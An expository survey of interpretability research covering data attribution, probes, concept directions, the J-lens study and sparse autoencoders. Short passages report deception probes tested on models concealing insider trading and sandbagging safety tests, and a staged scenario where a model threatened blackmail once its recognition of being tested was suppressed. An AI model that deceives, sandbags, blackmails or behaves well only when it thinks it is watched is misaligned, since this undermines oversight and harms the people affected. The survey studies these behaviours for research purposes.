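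Testing an attribution method by retraining takes too much computation for large language models. Heo and colleagues developed a way to compress gradients, which would otherwise take 16 gigabytes per training example for a model with 8 billion weights. They checked their method on GPT-2 by retraining, but on models with up to 32 billion weights they could only check whether its rankings agreed with those of EK-FAC. In the GPT-2 tests, closer agreement with EK-FAC usually went with better predictions of the results of retraining, so agreement is reasonable evidence that compression preserves what EK-FAC finds. It doesn't reveal errors that EK-FAC itself makes on large models.

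### Errors along the training run

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, study methods that follow an example's effect through the steps of training. They divide these methods' errors into mismatches between the formula and the actual training procedure, approximations within the formula, and small numerical differences between computer runs.

The most important mismatch was in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Existing formulas assume that each weight moves by the learning rate times its gradient, but most modern models use AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared both formulas with the true effect of leaving an example out of a single training step. The table gives the rank correlations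 at the highest and lowest learning rates they reported for three of their four models.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for the simple rule | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

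The right formula helps in every case, but it isn't enough at high learning rates. The formula approximates each step with a straight line, and the approximation is less accurate for larger steps. The errors also accumulate over the remaining steps, so the effects of examples from early in training are the hardest to estimate.

### Language models retrained without a pattern or a fact

A high score is hard to interpret without knowing which data the model learned from. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues arranged this by training one language model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without any sentence that their filters identified as containing a known property. They then selected test questions that only the first model answered correctly. The deleted sentences had evidently made the difference on these questions, so a good attribution method should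 rank those sentences highly.

The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts. The models used the GPT-2 design and learned from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammatical test compared a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one, and Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence by the difference between its scores for the two. They tested gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, and used BM25 for comparison. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property, for the best of the three methods and the largest models.

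| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Top ten with the property | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | Up to 30% | 100% |
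| Facts, mixed public texts | Right and wrong answers | Up to 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Right and wrong answers | Up to 26% | Lower |

K-FAC was the best of the three methods for all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar was best for facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest throughout. In most combinations of property, method and model size, sentences with the property scored higher on average than the rest. The exceptions were gradient similarity for words that need a negative, and both gradient similarity and K-FAC for reflexive pronouns.

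These rankings required an incorrect sentence for comparison, which a user would usually lack. When Sindlinger and colleagues used only the correct sentence, the results were similar for quantifiers, questions and facts, but the comparison was essential for the other two patterns.

Most of the highly ranked sentences without the full grammatical pattern were still related to it. For "the boy hurt himself", a related sentence might be "the boy hurt his knee", which also links a pronoun to the boy. For facts, the connection was often weaker. Among the top ten sentences that K-FAC found in Wikipedia, only 19% mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top ten and overlap with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues blame scaling all gradients to the same length, which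 gives a single name in a very short text more weight.

The facts were also hard to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences from Wikipedia lowered accuracy on well-supported facts by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. Some answers improved: without Warsaw as a competitor, for example, the model could correctly choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Only 261 of the 3,221 well-supported facts were answered correctly by the full model and incorrectly by the model trained without the supporting sentences.

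Dai and colleagues' results suggest that the method often hasn't failed when it gives a high rank to a sentence without the property. They trained five small language models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they identified the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't contain it. Retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy on the pattern more than retraining without random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every pattern in every model, and the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

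Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest had a smaller effect, so shared words don't explain the result. The influential sentences were also specific to their pattern, since deleting the sentences that influenced a different pattern lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points. They mostly shared grammatical structure with their pattern, and met some of its defining conditions at 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

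The two studies are consistent. A model can learn a pattern partly from sentences that don't contain it, so the percentages in the table understate how many of the top sentences mattered. But Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the top-ranked sentences, so it is unclear how many of the unexpected ones had a real effect. Some, such as the fragment "Buenos Aires, October 23.", look more like errors. Sindlinger and colleagues also used small models and only one training run for each amount of data. For larger models, they cite Ruis and colleagues, who found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. The Concept Influence method is designed to find more relevant examples by scoring them against a concept inside the network.

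### Repeated facts

Large training collections often state the same fact many times. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, such as that a certain function always returns a certain value, which the model could have learned only from the new documents. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of its top 50 were right. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout, because each function had a unique name.

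A score near 0 for each of the 50 documents can be correct, as it can for repeated passages in a prompt. But Yu and colleagues measured only how the documents ranked, and even tiny effects should rank the supporting documents above unrelated ones.

They traced much of the problem to the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, the gradient of the usual loss is:

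gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)]

A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore has its gradient multiplied by 0.01. Once the model has learned a fact well, the words that state it contribute almost nothing to the document's score, which then depends mostly on the rest of the text. Yu and colleagues removed the factor (1 − p) and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. This raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

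The change of loss was also tested by retraining on an existing collection of facts. Deleting the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% with the old loss and by 40% with the new one. For EK-FAC, using the new loss and averaging only the top ten tokens together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Some of the poor results of earlier methods therefore came from the choice of loss, which is much easier to change than the Hessian approximation.

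### Deleting influential examples to change behaviour

If influence scores are right, a developer should be able to strengthen or weaken a behaviour by deleting the right examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour they chose was refusing to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to encourage it most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most. They then deleted each group or doubled its weight, and fine-tuned the models again.

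The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the opposite direction from the prediction. Changing the weights by other amounts didn't help. But when Luo and colleagues kept the questions and rewrote the answers, the behaviour changed strongly in the intended direction, much more than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples.

The scores were therefore useful for finding examples that could change the model, but unreliable for predicting the effect of deleting them. Rewriting an example adds new information, so its success doesn't confirm the predictions about deletion. Deletion worked much better for Dai and colleagues, possibly because they trained small models from scratch. A model already trained on a huge collection of text may decline to answer for reasons that have little to do with the fine-tuning data.

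### Training randomness and groups of examples

Two training runs on the same data usually produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Ilyas and Engstrom show how this limits any method that predicts an output f from the choice of data. If p is the prediction and m is the average output over many runs on that data, then:

average of (p − f)² = (p − m)² + average of (f − m)²

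A better method can reduce only the first term on the right, because the second is the variation between runs, which is the same for every method. Suppose that deleting an example changes an output by 0.1 on average, while a different random start typically changes it by 0.5. Then no score for that example can reliably predict the output of the next model.

MAGIC avoids this problem by keeping the starting weights and the order of the data fixed. Its scores show what would have happened in this particular run with different training data, which is what someone needs to explain an existing model. Someone choosing data for a future model needs the average effect instead, and could estimate it by applying MAGIC to several runs. Both uses require enough access to repeat the training.

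The effects of individual examples also don't add up. In the mean example, deleting 3 raises the answer by 0.33 and deleting 10 lowers it by 2, a total of −1.67, but deleting both lowers it by 2.5. The difference can be much larger in a neural network. If either of two documents is enough to teach a fact, deleting one has no effect but deleting both removes the fact, as in network B, which needs only one of its inputs. If the model needs both documents to learn the fact, as in network A, deleting either one removes it, so each document gets full credit.

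A high linear datamodeling score doesn't rule out such errors, because it is measured on random subsets of the training data. If 50 documents state a fact and the tester deletes a random 1% of the data, the chance of deleting all 50 is about 1 in 10^100. The test would therefore almost never cover the case of an author who wants to know what the model would have learned without any of their work. Answering that question requires deleting all of the author's documents and training the model again.

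## What information do a network's activations hold, and does the network use it?

A training example can affect a network's answer only by changing the weights, which affect the answer only through the activations they produce. For most representation-oriented explanations, researchers start with a concept people already have, such as "verb" or "striped", and look for it in those activations. Finding the concept there doesn't show that the network uses it to produce the answer.

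### Probes and concept directions

A linear probe predicts a property from a layer's activations a1 to an:

score = v1a1 + v2a2 + … + vnan + c

A researcher runs the network on inputs with and without the property, saves the activations, and trains v and c while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the score predicts the property for new inputs, the layer holds information about it. The numbers v1 to vn also define a concept direction, because moving the activations in that direction raises the score.

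Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used such directions to ask whether a concept affects an image classifier's answers. They call the direction a concept activation vector. To get one for "striped", they train a linear classifier to separate striped pictures from random ones, sometimes with as few as 30 examples. They then measure how the score for a class, such as "zebra", responds to a small step in that direction:

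S(x) = gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations · v

TCAV score = share of the class's pictures for which S(x) > 0

A TCAV score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 90% of zebra pictures. Even a random set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. They found the expected links between red and fire engines and between stripes and zebras.

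The TCAV score counts only the sign of each effect, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. It also depends on the example pictures. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes attacks that change the result by slightly altering those pictures.

Networks A and B show another weakness. Take the concept "both inputs on". The activations (h1, h2) are (2,1) when both inputs are on, (1,0) when one is on and (0,0) when neither is. Several directions separate (2,1) from the other two perfectly:

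| Direction | Rule for "both on" | Effect on network A's output | Effect on network B's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | h1 > 1.5 | 0 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | h2 > 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | h1 + h2 > 2 | +1 | 0 |

For network B, the concept's TCAV score is 1 with the direction (1, 0) and 0 with either of the others. Only (1, 1) matches how the activations change when the second input turns on, and it correctly indicates no effect, since B outputs 1 whether that input is on or off. A perfectly accurate probe can therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about the concept's effect on the output.

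### Matching units to concepts and pictures

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked for concepts in single units instead of directions. They collected pictures in which people had labelled about 1,200 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, a program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, marks the regions above that level, and compares them with the labelled regions:

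overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

If a unit marks 100 pixels and lamps cover 60, with 40 in common, the overlap is 40/120, or 0.33. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap is above 0.04, a lenient threshold. They also asked people to judge the labels for units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the judges rated 71% of the automatic labels as good descriptions, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because the collection had too few words for simple colours and textures.

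Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, which replaced each unit with a weighted sum of the original units. The number of concepts with their own detector fell by 80%. But a rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it, and a linear probe would work equally well before and after. Network dissection can therefore miss a concept that the activations encode across many units.

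Feature visualisation starts from a unit and synthesises an input that excites it. A program begins with a random image and repeatedly adjusts every pixel:

new image = old image + step size × gradient of the unit's activation

The same procedure works for a concept direction. Kim and colleagues used it to check their directions for knitted textures, corgis and Siberian huskies, and obtained recognisable patterns.

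The image that activates a unit most strongly doesn't show how the unit responds to other inputs. If the inputs of the small networks can take any value from 0 to 1, h1 and h2 are both highest at (1,1). Their visualisations would therefore be identical, although h1 also responds to (1,0) and h2 doesn't.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found a more serious problem in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*. They built networks whose visualisations showed arbitrary pictures unrelated to what the units did on natural images, because the synthetic images activated a separate pathway. Ordinary networks also processed visualisations very differently from natural images. Visualisations are therefore better used to form guesses about a unit, which a researcher can then test on natural images.

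### Readable but unused

In both small networks, h1 is the number of inputs that are on, so a probe on h1 recovers this number without error. We can test whether the networks use it by setting h1 to 0 on the input (1,1). Network A still outputs 1 because its output depends only on h2. Network B's output falls from 1 to −1, so only network B uses h1.

No input produces h1 = 0 together with h2 = 1, so the input (1,0) allows a cleaner test. Setting h1 to 0 on that input produces the activations (0,0), which normally occur when neither input is on. Network A's output stays at 0 and network B's falls from 1 to 0, so the conclusion is the same.

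In large networks, a powerful probe may also learn the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task gives every word a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "run" might always be labelled an adjective. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the labels.

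selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe for parts of speech was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control. The difference, 26.0, is its selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% compared with 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 compared with 26.0).

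*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the activations may help a probe with the control task, because they encode which word is present. Its own method, which obtains the labels by prompting a language model, reached 74.48% on the control task, although another test suggested that it learned less by itself than other probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly the labels can be described using the activations, so a complicated probe makes the result worse.

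Selectivity and description length don't measure whether a network uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing a property from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe to detect the property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated both steps until no linear probe did better than always choosing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy was high before any removal, about 94%, because in this test it could see the word it had to predict.

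| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
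| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information made word prediction much worse. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

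The result for grammatical relations is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest, because removing 738 random directions was almost as harmful. The result for phrases is also limited, because they removed information about phrase boundaries at the end of the network, after earlier layers may have used it. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, as it does in training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, a slightly larger drop than random removal caused.

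Erasing even a yes-or-no property, such as the end of a phrase, required removing 22 directions. Removing one can leave the property readable elsewhere, and the network may then use that copy. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction therefore does not test necessity. Its probes were nearly perfect at tracking parity and matching brackets, while its control probes did no better than guessing. These results don't show whether the network uses the information. Researchers still have to test that, and they have to train a new probe after each ablation to see what remains.

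### Patching along a direction

Patching along a concept direction can create the opposite error, making a direction look used when it isn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. Take a network with one input x and three activations:

a = x, b = 0, c = x

output = 2b + c

The output always equals x, and all of the information passes through c. If we run the network on x = 0 and patch in the value from x = 1 along a direction that weights a and b equally, the sum a + b has to rise from 0 to 1, so the patch adds 0.5 to each. The output becomes 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, as if the network stored x along that direction. But a has no effect on the output, and b is 0 for every natural input. The patch used the information in a to activate the dormant pathway through b. Patching a and b separately reveals the mistake, because neither patch has any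 effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also reject intuitive, desirable explanations. They attributed the cases found in real language models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The example above is still a valid warning, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. Liu and Chen's later results for hidden pathways suggest that this varies with the model and the method.

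### Probes and steering in current language models

Probes can detect deception as well as grammar. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested them in different situations, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. The probe transferred well to new settings, but the researchers judged its performance insufficient for a robust defence. The results also don't show that the model used the direction the probe found when it produced the answers.

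A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with its target. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning would recover an answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. To control for this, the paper trained other probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes at the main layers outscored their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1.

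Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction to the activations during a run, to test whether behaviour changes as expected. The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that asking for a concept in the prompt worked better than every steering method it tested on two Gemma models. A direction calculated from the difference between average activations was among the best methods for detecting concepts, so a direction that detects a concept well may not control it well.

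### The J-space

In July 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a large study of both reading and use, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, needs no labelled examples. For each layer, it averages the effect of a small change in the activations on the final layer, over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final-layer activations at this or a later token) / ∂(activations at this layer)

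Multiplying J by the model's output weights gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations slightly along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. Applying the lens to a set of activations gives a ranked list of tokens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

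An older method, the tuned lens, trains a map from each layer to the final output. On prompts that require an intermediate step, it tends to return the answer instead of that step. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the J-lens comes from how the model responds to small changes, not from a map trained to predict outputs.

The J-space consists of activations that are sums of a few J-lens directions, usually at most 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. To test whether the model uses it, Anthropic's researchers swapped the amounts of two directions, such as "spider" and "ant", and left everything else unchanged. The model then gave the number of legs as 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet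 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers' clearest evidence that readable information can go unused comes from passages whose language is not named. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 read a question about a Spanish passage.

| Task | Is "Spanish" readable? | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
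| Continue the passage | Yes | None: the text stays in Spanish |
| Decide whether the passage changes language | Yes | None: the model still notices an inserted French sentence |

Across eight passages, the J-lens found the language about equally often in all four tasks, but only the answers to the first two kinds of question changed to match the swap. The model must have used information about Spanish to continue the passage, but not the copy that the J-lens reads.

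A network can also use information that the J-lens does not detect. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, though no character counts appeared in the J-lens lists. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, counts did appear, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65.

The study also split ordinary probe directions into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. For 90 questions with an intermediate step, the researchers built a direction for the intermediate concept from average activations. The J-space part made up only 10–15% of the direction's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed. For these questions, most of the probe direction had little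 direct effect on the answer.

The model often uses the same direction to answer different kinds of questions. Swapping the "France" direction for the "China" direction changed its answers about the capital, language and continent. Of 192 such swaps, which covered countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the predicted answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was weak in the J-space, and swaps of numbers worked poorly.

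Steering can also affect behaviour that matters for safety. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive but never did. The model's J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". The model sometimes threatened blackmail when these and related directions were removed. This suggests its good behaviour depended partly on recognising a test, though removing the directions may also have changed the text it wrote before acting.

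Results on other models are less clear. Outside researchers repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the results for multilingual prompts but not for poetry or arithmetic. For two-step factual questions, swapping the direction for the answer always worked better than swapping the direction for the intermediate concept. Some of the apparent effect of the intermediate concept may therefore have come from its similarity to the answer, as with "France" and "Paris". The questions may also have been too easy to require an intermediate step, or the model too weak for the effects to appear.

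Like probes and network dissection, the J-lens is also limited to concepts listed before the search begins. A concept without a single-token name, such as "prompt injection", appears only in pieces, if at all. An output containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the concepts are related. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tests whether the J-space records which concept plays which role.

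## Can activations be split into features that people can name?

Unlike those methods, a sparse autoencoder does not need a list of concepts in advance. It learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations, and people or language models then try to name the concept each direction, or feature, represents. Researchers adopted this approach because individual units in trained networks seemed too hard to name.

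### Superposition

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Units in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who worked on several early studies of single units, recalls two results from 2023. When Anthropic rated the units of a small language model for interpretability, the median unit scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure.

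The leading explanation was superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Take two units and three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0)

d2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activations are the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations and that feature's direction, and a ReLU sets negative results to 0. The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two.

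| Features active at strength 1 | Activations | Dot products | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is read correctly, but two active at once are each read at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore suits rare features. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 1% of the cases in which any is active. If each is active half the time, that figure is 57%. Both units are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to two.

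Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that researchers have mostly studied superposition with features that are rare and uncorrelated. In real data, many features occur together. If features 1 and 2 usually occurred together, a network could place them 60 degrees apart. Each would then raise the other's reading instead of lowering it, so the overlap would provide useful evidence as well as noise.

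Polysemantic units don't prove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes. The simplest is that the features are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the units. For example, two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) each affect both units, but the next layer can read each feature without error. The other two causes are features that don't correspond to directions, and representations that combine parts without having separate features.

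### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer. A sparse autoencoder is trained on a large collection of activation vectors, usually from one layer or from one point in the residual stream. This training does not change the language model.

The encoder turns an activation vector a into feature strengths, of which there may be many times more than there are activations:

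fi = max(0, ei · a + bi)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the dictionary, in which each feature has a direction di of length 1:

â = f1d1 + f2d2 + … + fmdm + c

Training adjusts ei, bi, di and c to lower a loss with two terms:

loss = |a − â|² + λ(f1 + f2 + … + fm)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, the sparsity term, penalises strong features and so keeps most features at 0 for any one input. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The idea is much older than language models, and Barez and colleagues trace it to decades of research on sparse coding.

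For the three features above, the ideal dictionary is d1, d2 and d3. With only feature 1 active and λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when f1 is 0.9 rather than the true value of 1, because the sparsity term penalizes larger values. Many newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features. With features 1 and 2 both active, an encoder that uses the same three directions outputs 0.5 for each, so even with the ideal dictionary, the reconstruction has the right direction but only half the length.

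To name a feature, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model to write a label for them. A second language model, given only the label, predicts which new passages will activate the feature, or how strongly each word will. The accuracy of these predictions is the label's score. This tests what activates the feature, but not how the feature affects the output, which researchers test by changing the feature's strength (steering). Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers raised it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

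### Features that split, absorb others or disappear

The size of the dictionary affects which features it contains. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger dictionary had several narrower ones. Such splitting is harmless if a user wants more detail, but it means there is no single correct list of features.

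Absorption is more troublesome, because it makes a label wrong in unexpected places. Chanin and colleagues described it in *A is for Absorption* (2024). A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" already represents that information. The sparsity term encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Using two separate features incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with a strength of only 1.41, so its penalty is 1.41λ. Someone who used the first feature to find words beginning with S would miss "short", even though the model's activations contain the information.

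Dictionaries also differ between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features appeared in every run. The other features may still describe something real, but they can't all belong to one natural set of parts that the method uncovers.

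The dictionary doesn't capture everything in the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much performance a language model loses when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its real activations at a single point in the residual stream. The model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Replacing activations at several layers, as the study of multi-step computations requires, could make its predictions even worse.

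Common ways of reporting the error hide this. Suppose a model's loss is 2 normally, 12 when a researcher sets the activations to 0, and 2.5 with the reconstruction. The dictionary then "recovers" 95% of the loss, but an increase from 2 to 2.5 is large for a language model. In reply to Bushnaq, Leo Gao agreed that such percentages are misleadingly high, but proposed judging dictionaries by how well people can explain their features as well as by their error. Neel Nanda thought it was difficult to convert the error into computing power, and guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful despite their errors. His guess is reasonable for finding clues, but a researcher who wants to rule something out has to worry about what the reconstruction misses.

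### Comparisons with simpler methods

If dictionaries split activations into the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets for detecting properties of text. They compared probes on features with ordinary probes on activations, and chose conditions in which a dictionary ought to help, such as very few examples, wrong labels or a shift in the kind of text. Probes on features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing the best method for each dataset gave no consistent improvement.

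The steering benchmark *AxBench* included sparse autoencoders as well as the methods described earlier. The table gives averages over two Gemma models and two layers in each. Guessing scores 0.5 for detection, and the maximum steering score is 2.

| Method | Detecting a concept | Steering towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
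| Asking in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Part of the detection result comes from bad labels. When the researchers chose the feature using labelled examples instead of its existing label, the detection score rose to about 0.91, but steering didn't improve. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that the features that respond to a concept in the input are often not the ones that produce it in the output. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, which brought it close to methods that learn from labelled examples.

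Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders but published negative results on them in March 2025. The team tested methods of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe did this almost perfectly. No single autoencoder feature matched it even on the training data, and probes on about 20 features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on new kinds of request. Training the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes a wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems on which researchers can measure progress.

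Defenders reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that a researcher who already has a concept and labelled examples should expect a probe to do better, because it is trained on exactly that concept. A dictionary is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. This answers the comparisons with probes well, but it makes the quality of the features matter more, because a user searching for an unknown concept has no labelled examples to help them notice a misleading feature.

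### Random networks and planted features

A dictionary that finds real structure in a trained network should find much less in a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) includes sparse autoencoders among the methods that can give plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon, in which standard statistics found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. In language models, dictionaries trained on activations from a model with random weights can get label scores close to those of dictionaries for the trained model.

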